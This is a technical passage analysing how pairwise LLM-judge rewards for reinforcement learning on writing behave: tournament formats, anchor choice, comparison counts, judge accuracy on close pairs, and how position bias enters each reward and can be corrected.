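In double elimination, a sample leaves the tournament only after two defeats. Samples that have lost once continue in a separate losers' bracket. One unlucky verdict therefore can't eliminate a good story, though the story then needs more matches to win the tournament. With 8 samples, seven must lose twice, so the tournament takes 14 matches, or 15 if the winner also loses once. Zhang and colleagues assigned starting positions at random in this format. Adding seeding would have required more computation than seeded single elimination.

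The Swiss system, which MiniMax used to choose its references, eliminates no samples and pairs those with the same record in each round. Eight samples play three rounds of four matches. If the judge is consistent, one sample finishes with three wins, three with two, three with one and one with none. The program breaks ties by adding up the wins of each sample's opponents, so among samples with two wins, those that faced stronger opponents rank higher.

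Zhang and colleagues state that the number of comparisons in the Swiss system grows as N log N. For 8 samples, three rounds of four matches make 12 comparisons, fewer than either elimination format. Zhang and colleagues still preferred seeded single elimination, because a policy trained with it performed almost as well as one trained with the full round robin.

### Repeated tournaments

Yang and colleagues handle unlucky pairings differently in Tournament-GRPO. They run several knockout tournaments on the same group and shuffle the samples before every round. In the simplest version, the judge compares two samples at a time, and the winner gets one point and advances. With 8 samples, the champion of one tournament earns 3 points, the losing finalist 2, the two losing semi-finalists 1 each, and the other four none.

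After M tournaments, the program adds up each sample's points and rescales the totals within the group:

r = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

Here s is the sample's total, and s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest totals in the group. The best sample therefore gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Yang and colleagues then add 1 for any sample that follows the required output format. A badly formatted sample with the highest total therefore gets the same reward, 1, as a correctly formatted sample with the lowest total.

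In one example, from a training run with two tournaments per group, the prompt asked for the methodology section of a study on poor sanitation in low-cost housing in South Africa. One sample explained its choice of neighbourhoods and participants and earned 3 points. Another was relevant but less well organised, with odd phrases such as "Queenship and Reliability", and earned none. Rescaling the points and adding 1 for format gave rewards of 2 and 1. The better sample therefore received the full reward with half of the 6 points available across the two tournaments.

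A single tournament gives a very uneven reward. The rescaled values are 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33 and four zeros, which GRPO converts into advantages of 2.02, 1.07, 0.12, 0.12 and four of −0.83. Half the group gets the same negative advantage. This includes the second-best sample if it meets the best one in the first round, which has a 1 in 7 chance of happening.

Repeating the tournament evens out such accidents, but the average rewards still differ from those of a round robin. If the judge always picked the better of two samples, the best sample would earn 3 points in every tournament. The second-best would average 10/7, or about 1.43, because it would lose whenever it met the best. Over very many tournaments, the rescaled rewards of the eight samples would approach 1, 0.48, 0.33, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0. A round robin would give the second-best sample 0.86. Repeated knockouts therefore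 direct far more of the training towards the best sample in each group, partly because a win earns one point in any round. Yang and colleagues note that a developer could weight the rounds differently, but they kept equal points for simplicity.

In another version, the judge reads four samples together and picks two winners. With 8 samples, the first round has two sets of four and leaves four samples, and the second and last round leaves two. These two finalists get 2 points each, the two samples eliminated in the second round get 1 each, and the other four get none. Coming second in a set therefore earns as much as coming first. Yang and colleagues tried both versions with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 tournaments per group, and more tournaments did not always produce a better model.

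### How many comparisons each method needs

The table shows the number of comparisons for one prompt. The last column gives the number of judge calls for 8 samples, with two calls per pair for methods that show each pair in both orders.

| Method | Formula | 8 samples | 16 samples | Judge calls, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random opponent (BRPO) | N − 1 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Greedy anchor (ArenaRL) | N − 1 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
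| Swiss system (ArenaRL) | (N/2) log₂ N | 12 | 32 | 24 |
| Seeded single elimination (ArenaRL) | 2N − 2 | 14 | 30 | 28 |
| Double elimination (ArenaRL) | 2N − 2 | 14 | 30 | 28 |
| Round robin (ArenaRL) | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 56 |
| Round robin (Yang and colleagues' baseline) | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 28 |
| M tournaments, sets of two | M(N − 1) | 7M | 15M | 7M |
| M tournaments, sets of four | M(N/2 − 1) | 3M | 7M | 3M |

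ArenaRL judges each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls in all five of its formats. BRPO with a single vote does not, and Tournament-GRPO shuffles the samples so that the order of presentation doesn't favour the same ones each time. Judging in both orders affects the number of calls as much as the format does. With eight samples, 28 calls are enough for seeded elimination in both orders, a round robin in one order, or four binary tournaments.

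The number of calls is also a poor measure of cost when the texts are long, because the amount the judge reads per call varies. A binary tournament on 8 samples takes 7 calls and gives the judge 14 texts to read. A tournament with sets of four takes 3 calls but gives it 12 texts, and a round robin in one order gives it 56. For research reports, which can run to thousands of words, reading probably accounts for most of the cost.

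Formats with fewer comparisons save more judge calls as groups get larger. Zhang and colleagues used groups of 16 for their main experiments on writing and travel planning. At that size, if the judge sees each pair in both orders, seeded elimination takes 60 calls per prompt and a round robin takes 240. However, the judge can make all the comparisons in a round robin at the same time, whereas seeded elimination has five stages that must run in order. A developer running many copies of the judge in parallel may therefore find that seeded elimination saves proportionally less time than it saves calls.

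### Between a fixed anchor and a round robin

BRPO and the greedy anchor both use the policy's own samples, but they are structured like a fixed-anchor reward. They compare all samples with one opponent and never with one another. If the opponent is unusually strong or weak, the whole group can lose or win, which cannot happen in a round robin without ties. This is why BRPO needs its rule against lopsided groups.

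As in within-group comparison, the opponent comes from the current policy, so it changes at every step and tends to improve as the policy does. The policy's win rate against it is therefore a poor measure of progress. A random opponent is just another sample, so the others should beat it half the time on average, whether the policy writes badly or well. Jia and colleagues preferred such an opponent to the best sample of an earlier group because the policy would soon outperform an older text.

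The symmetry does not hold for a greedy opponent. The policy generates the greedy story differently from the other samples, so it may be consistently better or worse than they are. If it beats 70% of the random samples, most of them will lose under a win-or-loss reward. ArenaRL avoids this problem by ranking scores. But a greedy sample is more predictable than a random one, because the same policy should write nearly the same text each time it gets the same prompt. A random opponent adds a second source of chance to the reward, since a story can win against one member of its group and lose against another.

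## How finely can each reward tell two samples apart?

The resolution of a reward is the smallest difference in quality between two samples that reliably gives them different rewards. It depends on the rule that turns verdicts into rewards and on how often the judge is right about similar texts. The effect of the rule is easiest to see with a judge that makes no mistakes.

### Four stories and one anchor

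In the lighthouse example, the four stories A, B, C and D are ordered from best to worst. Each story gets 1 for beating the fixed anchor R and 0 for losing to it. The table shows the results for every possible position of R in the order, and the last row shows the results of a round robin.

| Comparison | Rewards of A, B, C, D | Advantages | Pairs with different rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| R better than A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 6 |
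| R between A and B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 3 of 6 |
| R between B and C | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 4 of 6 |
| R between C and D | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 | 3 of 6 |
| R worse than D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 6 |
| Round robin | 1, ⅔, ⅓, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 6 of 6 |

When R lies between B and C, the policy learns nothing about what makes A better than B. When R is better or worse than all four stories, the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

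A win-or-loss reward against one anchor can only split a group into winners and losers. If k of the G samples win, k(G − k) pairs have different rewards. For a group of 8, the best case is four wins and four losses, which separates 16 of the 28 pairs. For a group of 16, the best case separates 64 of the 120 pairs. A round robin with a judge that makes no mistakes separates every pair but, like ArenaRL's ranking, ignores how much better one sample is than another.

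*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how the choice of anchor affects evaluations of finished models. It compared the answers of 22 models to 750 prompts, a third of them for creative writing. Each model served in turn as the anchor, and the resulting ranking was checked against one based on comparisons between all pairs of models. Mid-ranked anchors gave the best match, and the strongest and weakest models gave the worst. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. A developer who uses the best available model to write the anchors may therefore get little information from many prompts, at least until the policy approaches that model's level.

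### How often does an anchor give no signal?

Suppose that each sample in a group of G beats the anchor with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them win is p multiplied by itself G times, and the chance that all of them lose is 1 − p multiplied by itself G times. Either outcome makes every advantage zero, so

P(no signal) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance p of beating the anchor | No signal, 8 samples | No signal, 16 samples |
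|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% |

The formula is symmetric, so a policy that wins 10% of the time has as many unusable groups as one that wins 90%. At p = 0.95 and 8 samples, the policy has to write about three groups for each one it can learn from. Larger groups help but require more samples and judge calls. As the policy improves, p rises, so an anchor that works well at the start of training can stop working later.

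A developer who watches only the average win rate will underestimate how many groups carry no signal. If p is 0.75 on every prompt, 10% of groups of 8 carry no signal. If p is 0.95 on half the prompts and 0.55 on the other half, the average win rate is still 0.75, but 34% of groups carry no signal. Any variation in p between prompts raises this share, because the formula is convex in p.

The groups that do produce a signal at high p can also mislead. If all eight samples in a group are truly better than the anchor, and the judge wrongly prefers the anchor in 5% of comparisons, about 28% of such groups will contain exactly one loss. GRPO gives the losing sample an advantage of −2.65 and each of the other seven 0.38. A single mistake by the judge therefore produces the largest advantage, positive or negative, that the formula allows in a group of eight.

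### Ties, grades, repeated votes and several anchors

Allowing ties gives the reward a third level. Suppose each sample wins 80% of its comparisons, ties 15% and loses 5%. In groups of 8 samples, all the rewards are then equal 17% of the time. If the judge had to pick a winner and the ties split evenly between wins and losses, the win rate would be 87.5% and all the rewards would be equal 34% of the time.

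The extra level is informative only if the judge declares ties where the texts are close. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that judges comparing how relevant two passages were to a search query declared more ties as the passages became harder to tell apart. On one of the test sets, even the least accurate judge was right more than 85% of the time when it named a winner. This evidence is only indirect, because comparing two stories by the same policy is a different task.

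Graded rewards can still separate the samples when the anchor is badly placed. If the judge gives A, B, C and D scores of 9, 8, 7 and 5, and gives a weak anchor 4, all four stories win, but their margins are 5, 4, 3 and 1. The advantages are the same as with an anchor in the middle of the group. This works as long as the scale can record the different margins. On a five-level scale, a judge might strongly favour all four stories over the weak anchor, and the advantages would again be zero.

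The results of Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that grades help a great deal with extreme anchors. Their judge also used five levels, from a clear loss to a clear win. Two models received different verdicts in 45% of cases with o3 as the anchor, and in 61% with the best anchor. Since o3 beat every model on two thirds of the prompts, verdicts of win, tie or loss could have separated two models in fewer than a quarter of cases. The rest of the 45% must have come from the difference between slight and clear losses. They also estimated by simulation that detecting a slight advantage of one model over another takes 1,143 prompts, or 930 if the evaluation uses the size of each win.

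Even a graded reward compares A and B only indirectly, through two separate judge calls. Neither call includes both stories, and the errors of both calls affect the difference between the rewards. Zhang and colleagues give this as the weakness of ranking samples against a greedy anchor, which measures how far each sample exceeds the anchor but may miss a subtle difference between two samples.

A developer can also ask the judge to vote several times on each pair. If the reward is the share of votes won, four votes allow five different rewards. Alternatively, the developer can require a sample to win every vote. If a sample wins each vote with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it wins both of two votes with probability 0.90. Requiring two wins instead of one then lowers the share of groups of 8 without a signal from 66% to 44%. This improvement comes entirely from chance losses,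 though, which may have little to do with quality when the anchor is much weaker than the samples.

Several anchors of different strengths are a better remedy. With one anchor between A and B, one between B and C and one between C and D, the four stories beat 3, 2, 1 and 0 anchors. Dividing by three gives 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, the same rewards as the round robin. But this takes 12 comparisons instead of the round robin's 6, and the developer would have to know in advance where the policy's samples will fall. If all three anchors are worse than D, the additional comparisons add only the judge's errors. A round robin avoids this problem because the opponents are always at the policy's own level.

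### Forced differences between equal samples

A ranking has the opposite weakness. Suppose A, B, C and D are equally good and the judge, which must name a winner, chooses at random. A round robin of four produces 6 wins, which the samples can't share equally. In 37.5% of such groups, the judge's guesses form a complete ranking with no ties and rewards of 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. The policy then receives the same advantages as it would from four stories of clearly different quality, although the correct advantage for every story is zero.

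In a group of 8 equally good samples, random verdicts produce win rates with a standard deviation of about 0.19. A perfect ranking of 8 samples that differ in quality produces 0.33. Noise alone therefore produces more than half the spread of a perfect ranking, even without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

A fixed anchor can also reward chance differences between equal samples. If each of 8 equal samples has a 50% chance of beating the anchor, almost every group will contain both wins and losses, all due to chance. But when 8 similar stories are all clearly better than the anchor, a reliable judge gives each of them 1, and the policy doesn't change. A strict ranking can't give them all the same reward. A within-group reward can do so only if the judge may declare ties or the program discards verdicts that change when the judge reads the pair again.

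### How often are judges right about close pairs?

The damage from forced differences depends on the judge's accuracy, which is often low for creative writing. Jia and colleagues tested their judge on two sets of Chinese text pairs with known preferences. It chose the preferred text in 57.5% of 1,036 pairs of cultural and creative writing and 54.8% of 831 pairs of everyday writing, such as messages and social media posts, where guessing would give 50%. The same judge scored 87.4% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, so the low scores reflect the difficulty of predicting preferences about writing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53.0% and 46.8% on the two writing sets.

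Seeing both texts does not necessarily make a judge better at this task. A pointwise reward model that Jia and colleagues trained on their full set of about 200,000 preference pairs scored 64.7% and 62.8%. The pairwise judge was trained on only about 10,000 writing pairs, so comparing the two models' scores doesn't isolate the effect of seeing both texts.

Taking eight votes per pair raised the judge's accuracy slightly, from 57.5% to 59.2% on creative writing and from 54.8% to 57.6% on everyday writing. If every vote had been independent and had the same chance of being right, a majority of eight would have reached about 66% and 60%. The shortfall suggests that many errors are not random. On some pairs the judge repeatedly prefers the wrong text, so more votes don't correct the error.

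An accuracy of 57.5% makes any single group very noisy. If the judge has this accuracy on every pair in a round robin of 8 samples, the best sample will win 57.5% of its matches on average and the worst 42.5%, a gap of 15 percentage points. Chance alone moves each sample's win rate by about 19 points. Training can still make progress because random errors partly cancel over thousands of prompts while the small correct signal adds up, though the judge's systematic errors add up too.

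Judges seem to do much better on research reports. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, built a test from reports by different research agents on the same question. To make the test difficult, they paired only reports of similar length whose scores were at most 10 points apart out of 100, or 30 points apart for one source of tasks with a coarser scale. On 160 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the better report in 91.9% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 81.9% and DeepSeek-R1 in 75.0%.

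Ranking more reports at once was much harder. Across 33 sets of four reports, GPT-4.1 got the order right only 33% of the time, and the best judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 61% of the time. The judges read all four reports in one call, so the results are more relevant to Tournament-GRPO's sets of four than to a round robin.

Liu and colleagues also had judges score each report separately. On pairs of reports, this was less accurate than direct comparison by an average of 24.8 percentage points. The Qwen3 model's accuracy was 81.3% with comparison and 52.5% with separate scores. The judges gave most reports either 80 or 85, so many pairs tied, and ties counted as wrong answers.

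*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) supports the same conclusion for shorter answers. It used a judge to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The judge captured 21.1% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones when it scored the answers separately, and 61.2% when it compared them directly.

The accuracies on research reports probably overstate how accurate a judge would be during training. The reports came from 19 families of agents, so they differ from each other more than 8 samples from one policy would. Other judge models produced the correct answers using detailed rubrics, and three annotators then checked them. The annotators initially agreed in 63% of cases, and Liu and colleagues dropped any case on which the annotators could not reach a consensus. This removed many of the close pairs that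 a policy in training would produce. GPT-4.1 had also helped to score some of the reports at an early stage, which may have given it an advantage.

### Reports that are equally good

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge can recognise that two reports are equally good. Its system uses GPT-5.5 to check each report against criteria for the task and to compare reports in pairs. The system agreed with a human reviewer on 69 of 80 pairs (86%). It missed all 7 pairs that the reviewer had called ties, but chose the wrong winner in only 4 of the other 73. Because the sample included pairs with small, medium and large differences, these results are better evidence of overall accuracy than of accuracy on close pairs.

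A second experiment is closer to training conditions. Wu and colleagues took 40 reports and produced an improved, a worsened and an equally good version of each, so the texts being compared shared most of their content. A judge compared the versions with one another and with reports from other systems, and the program calculated a score for each. This method correctly identified 32 of the 40 improvements, 19 of the 40 deteriorations and 26 of 39 equally good versions. When the judge instead applied the same criteria to each report separately, it correctly identified 6, 14 and 29 respectively.

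Comparison was therefore much better at detecting improvements and slightly worse at recognising equality. It could recognise equality because the system treated any difference below 1.7 points as a tie. Wu and colleagues chose this threshold, and the one for separate scoring, to give the best results on these same revisions, so both methods would probably do worse on new ones. Still, the result suggests that a within-group reward could guard against forced differences by treating samples as tied when their scores are very close, provided the developer has some human judgements to set the threshold.

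### Which errors matter most?

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that errors on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when two texts differ by 0.2 in strength, the weaker one still has a 45% chance of winning. When they differ by 3, its chance falls to 5%, so a wrong verdict is strong evidence of a fault in the judge. In the four-story example, a wrong verdict between A and B swaps their rewards, but if the two stories are almost equally good, the policy loses little by learning more from B.

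They tested six judges on 200 human-graded student essays. Each judge read every pair of essays in its test once in each order. Five of the judges picked the same winner both times in 62 to 78% of the closest quarter of pairs and in 84 to 95% of the most distant quarter. The sixth, a small Gemma model, did so in only 19% of the closest pairs. Yet a ranking based on all its verdicts correlated at 0.67 with the human grades, about the same as GPT-5.4-mini's.

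This is only partly reassuring for training. The Gemma model could produce a good ranking because the essays ranged from poor to excellent, and the information for the ranking came from its verdicts on pairs far apart in quality. Few pairs of samples from a trained policy are that far apart. Brocai and Becker note that close pairs matter more when the texts are of similar quality.

### Averaging over opponents

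When a sample is compared with several opponents, the random errors in the judge's verdicts partly cancel. The Bradley-Terry model gives the size of this effect for two samples whose strengths differ by a small amount d, assuming that all texts are of similar strength and that the judge's verdicts are independent.

Against one anchor, the better sample's chance of winning is about d/4 higher than the other's. The difference between the two rewards has a standard deviation of about √(1/2), so the signal-to-noise ratio is d/4 divided by √(1/2), or about 0.35d.

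In a round robin of N samples, the two samples being compared share N − 2 opponents, each of which adds d/4 to the expected difference in wins. Their own match adds d/2, because a win for one is a loss for the other. The expected difference is therefore Nd/4, with a standard deviation of √(N/2). This makes the signal-to-noise ratio √N times as large as with one anchor, or 2.8 times as large for a group of 8.

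To match this, a developer would have to compare each sample with N anchors, which takes more than twice as many comparisons. The round robin is more efficient because each verdict gives information about two training samples, whereas a comparison with an anchor gives information about only one. The calculation also fits the gains that Wang and colleagues saw from adding anchors.

Wu and colleagues tested how the number of opponents affects score estimates for research reports. They removed one of seven research systems from their results and re-estimated its overall score from only some of its comparisons with the other six. With one opponent per question, the estimate differed from the full result by an average of 0.73 points out of 100. The average difference fell to 0.32 with two opponents and 0.19 with three. With two opponents, most systems kept their rank from the full results, but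 Claude's and LongCat's systems, whose full scores were less than half a point apart, did so in only 74% and 78% of trials. The experiment doesn't test whether the judge's full results are correct.

The calculation above assumed independent verdicts, but comparisons that share a text also share the judge's errors about that text. Suppose the judge overrates the anchor by 1 unit of strength. Every sample that should win half its comparisons now wins 27%. The samples' order does not change, but the share of groups of 8 without a signal rises from 0.8% to about 8%. Overrating BRPO's random opponent has the same effect within a group, but the next group has a different opponent. In a round robin, overrating D takes wins away from A, B and C without changing their order, and D rises above its proper place.

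An error about the sample itself is more serious because it can affect every one of that sample's comparisons. If a judge overvalues precise figures, a report full of them will tend to beat all seven opponents, and would tend to beat seven anchors too. Adding opponents makes the reward for such a report more consistent but not more accurate. Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong verdicts on reports that at least two judges had misjudged. In 63.5% of them, the judge had based its decision on features outside the rubric, such as how recent the citations were.

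## How does position bias enter each reward?

The order in which a judge reads two texts can change its verdict. A fixed anchor can take the same position in every comparison, so the order affects all samples in a group alike. When the judge compares samples with each other, some come first more often than others, which can change their ranking.

### Which place do judges favour?

Jia and colleagues found position bias while preparing data for their judge. They showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,000 pairs of texts, each in both orders. An unbiased judge would have scored the first text higher half the time, but Claude did so about 60% of the time. They kept only the pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders and fine-tuned their own judge on Claude's explanations. Even so, the new judge at first favoured the second text.

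*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most judges favoured the first text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that GPT-4 leaned towards the first text and ChatGPT towards the second. Even a single model can lean either way. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. When the same model compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict changed with the order on 329 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second on 273 of these and whichever came first on 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary even more strongly, by 794 pairs to 1. Developers therefore need to measure the bias with the judge, prompt and kind of text they use in training.

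*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studied position bias on 22 tasks. It measured how often a judge picks the same text after the texts swap places, whether the judge favours one position, and whether it gives the same verdict when shown the same input again. The version published in 2025 concludes that the bias is not due to chance and that it varies greatly between judges and tasks. The bias depends only weakly on the length of the texts but strongly on the difference in their quality.

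A judge can also be inconsistent without leaning strongly to one side. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) kept their verdict after the texts swapped places in only 64.8% of comparisons. They chose whichever text came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. The lean was strongest when they judged relevance and weakest when they judged naturalness.

### Stories and research reviews

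Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, measured position bias on texts closer to those used in this kind of training. The creative texts averaged about 3,500 tokens (words or parts of words), and the clinical systematic reviews about 4,800. The table shows how often each judge chose the same position in both orders, and so preferred a different text each time.

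| Judge | Creative writing | Systematic reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B without thinking | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

These rates do not show which position each judge favoured. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no position bias on the summaries in *BayesJudge*, so the results carry over poorly between tasks.

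A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. On the creative texts, Kimi-K2.6 agreed with the human preference 55.9% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4%, averaged over both orders. A judge that changes its verdict when the order is swapped is right in exactly one of the two orders, so if neither judge declared ties, DeepSeek was right on about 72% of the pairs where it kept its verdict, and Kimi on about 57%. Running DeepSeek in both orders and discarding contradictions would leave few verdicts, but they would be fairly accurate.

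The order may also affect what a judge notices. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges compared original machine learning research with versions that contained a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position biases. When it chose the original in only one of the two orders, its explanation for that correct choice identified the flaw in 92.0% of cases.

### When the anchor always comes first

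The Bradley-Terry model can include position bias as a bonus b for the first text:

P(first beats second) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(second) − s(first) − b))

If a judge picks the first of two equally good texts 60% of the time, b is about 0.41. Placing the anchor R first in every comparison then has the same effect as using an anchor that is 0.41 stronger. Four stories exactly as good as R would each win 40% of the time instead of 50%. Their expected rewards and the expected group mean are all 0.4, so GRPO removes the shift when it subtracts the group mean.

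The shift in win probability varies somewhat with story quality. A story that would win 50% of the time drops by 10 percentage points, and one that would win 90% drops by about 4. The stories stay in the same order, but the gaps between their win probabilities change. With a graded reward based on the margin, a judge that always adds half a point to the first text lowers every margin by half a point, and the subtraction cancels this exactly.

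Position bias still changes how well the reward distinguishes samples within a group. The table gives the share of groups of 8 in which all samples win or all lose when the anchor is shown first.

| Win rate without bias | No bias | Judge favours first text 60:40 | Judge favours second text 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 56% | 29% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 43% | 29% | 56% |

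A bias against the samples leaves more groups without a signal while the policy is weak and fewer once it is strong. When the policy is level with the anchor, a 60:40 bias does almost no harm. With a 90:10 bias, the same policy's samples would win only 10% of the time, 43% of groups would carry no signal, and the signal-to-noise ratio between two similar samples would fall by 40%.

The cancellation requires the bonus to be the same for every sample. The results of *PRIMEAPE* suggest this is only roughly true. If one story differs from R mainly in relevance and another mainly in naturalness, the judge may give R a larger bonus when comparing it with the first.

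BRPO uses its rewards of 1 and −1 as advantages without subtracting the mean. If the random opponent always came first, equally good samples would win 40% of the time and have an average advantage of −0.2. This would push them all down equally, which does little harm for the same reason that the opponent's automatic −1 does little harm.

### When samples meet each other

Now suppose that the four stories A, B, C and D are equally good and play a round robin in which the earlier letter always comes first. A comes first in all three of its comparisons, B in two, C in one and D in none. The same 60:40 judge produces these expected rewards:

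| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against R, with R first | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The same, minus the group mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round robin in a set order | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| The same, minus the group mean | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.10 |

Subtracting the mean doesn't remove position bias in the round robin, because the mean is already 0.5 and the bias lies in the differences between samples. With 8 equally good samples, the expected win rate again runs from 60% for the first to 40% for the last. This 20-point gap is larger than the 15-point gap between the best and worst samples when a judge is right 57.5% of the time, as Jia and colleagues' judge was on creative writing. After GRPO's normalization, the first sample would have an average advantage of about 0.5 and the last about −0.5.

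In a knockout, position bias compounds over the rounds. Suppose 8 samples are equally good and the one shown first wins each match 60% of the time. A sample shown first in all three of its matches then has a 22% chance of winning the tournament (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), compared with 6% for one always shown second and 12.5% for any sample if there were no bias. Position bias can also make preferences circular.

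How much this harms training depends on how the program orders the samples. If it numbers them at random, a sample's number is unrelated to its text, so the policy cannot learn to write texts that come first. The errors then cancel over many groups and only add noise. If the program instead numbered samples in the order the policy finishes them, shorter stories would tend to come first, and a judge that favours the first text would reward short stories throughout training.

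### Putting the sample second

Lei and colleagues deliberately put the sample second. They expect the judge to favour the first text, citing the 2023 result, and want the policy to improve by winning from the worse position. Judging in only one order also kept the cost of a training run to about $54 instead of about $107.

Placing the sample second lowers its reward only if the judge, Qwen-Plus, favours the first text on these tasks. If it favours the second, every sample gets a bonus, and the anchor stops distinguishing between good samples sooner. Either way, the samples keep their order if the shift is constant. PPO, which most runs used, does not subtract a group mean, but its reward-predicting network can learn to predict 0.4 instead of 0.5.

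For a single anchor, a fixed position is better than a random one, because random positions would give the bonus to some samples in a group and not others. Under a 90:10 bias, randomizing would lower the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.21d to 0.13d for two samples near the anchor's level whose strengths differ by a small amount d. A fixed position still leaves the shifted win rate uncorrected, so a policy as good as its anchor will appear worse or better than it is.

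### Judging in both orders

In ArenaRL, Zhang and colleagues add each response's scores from both presentation orders. Suppose response A deserves 8.0 and response B deserves 8.2, and the judge adds half a point to whichever comes first. With A first, the scores are 8.5 for A and 8.2 for B, so A wrongly wins. With B first, they are 8.0 and 8.7. The totals are 16.5 for A and 16.9 for B, so B correctly wins.

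Zhang and colleagues state that this eliminates the bias, which is true if coming first adds the same number of points to every text. If it adds 1 point to A and half a point to B, A's total gains an undeserved half point relative to B's. The second call also can't fully correct a verdict in which the judge overlooked a flaw, although adding the scores counts the flaw once.

If a judge only names winners, the program has no scores to add. It can count contradictory verdicts as ties, but this may leave many pairs undecided. Under the 60:40 bias, two equally good samples would tie 52% of the time if the verdicts were independent, and neither would have an advantage.

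Asking the judge twice in the same order takes as many calls as asking once in each order, but it doesn't reduce position bias. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1 but was also among the most position-biased judges. When BRPO uses several votes, the order therefore matters. Under the 60:40 bias, a sample that is as good as its opponent wins two independent votes 16% of the time if it is shown second in both. With one vote in each order, it wins both 24% of the time, close to the 25% expected from an unbiased judge.

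### Shuffling

Yang and colleagues shuffle the samples in Tournament-GRPO. This requires no extra calls and gives every sample the same chance of the favored position, but the bias still affects each match. If the better of two samples leads by 1 in strength, an unbiased judge picks it 73% of the time. With a random order, this falls only to 72% under a 60:40 bias, but to 60% under a 90:10 bias. Running more tournaments averages out some of this randomness but requires more calls.

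A round robin can reduce position bias more than shuffling does, without adding comparisons. With 8 samples, each is in 7 comparisons, and a balanced schedule can put it first in 3 or 4 of them. The expected win rates of equally good samples then lie between 48.6% and 51.4%, instead of between 40% and 60%.

Shuffling is most useful when the judge reads four samples at once, because judging them in all 24 possible orders would take far too much compute. It is unclear how strong position bias is in such lists. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the most position bias when a judge ranked a list directly, and the least when it first stated its preferences between pairs. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), however, judges ranked five answers at a time, and an answer's chance of being ranked first ranged only from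 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position in the list, compared with 20% if position had no effect.

### Correcting the judge

Jia and colleagues instead reduced the bias while training their judge. Their data contained every pair in both orders, so a judge that always favoured one position could not earn a high reward. They also weighted the advantages of correct verdicts according to how often the judge chose each position in the current batch. If the judge prefers the first text in 60 of 100 comparisons, the program multiplies the advantage by 40/50, or 0.8, when the judge correctly chooses the first text, and by 60/50, or 1.2, when it correctly chooses the second.

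The share of verdicts for the first text moved towards 50% even without these weights. The weights mainly reduced how much this share varied from batch to batch. This method requires a developer to train a judge, but adds no calls during the policy's training.

However, a judge can average 50% and still give inconsistent verdicts on individual pairs. It could choose whichever text came first in both orders on half of the close pairs, and whichever came second on the other half. The training pairs were also easier than many pairs from a single policy, because Jia and colleagues had selected pairs with a large difference in reward. Position bias depends strongly on the difference in quality, so a judge that is balanced on these pairs may still favor one position on closer ones.

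*LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) describes a correction that leaves the judge unchanged. The developer measures how often the judge picks each place over many pairs shown in both orders, and then adjusts its probabilities:

p̂ = αp / (αp + 1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the judge assigns to the first text, and the developer chooses α so that each position wins half the time. If the judge assigns 0.6 to the first of two equally good texts, an α of ⅔ corrects this to 0.5. Once α is set, one call per pair is enough. But the correction needs informative probabilities, which judges that reason before their verdict often fail to give. It also applies the same α to every pair.

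## What does each reward train the policy towards, and what if preferences are circular?

A fixed-anchor reward trains the policy to beat the same text throughout training, while a within-group reward trains it to beat its own current writing, so the goal changes whenever the policy does. If preferences are circular, the two rewards can lead to different policies, and within-group training may never converge.

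### The two objectives

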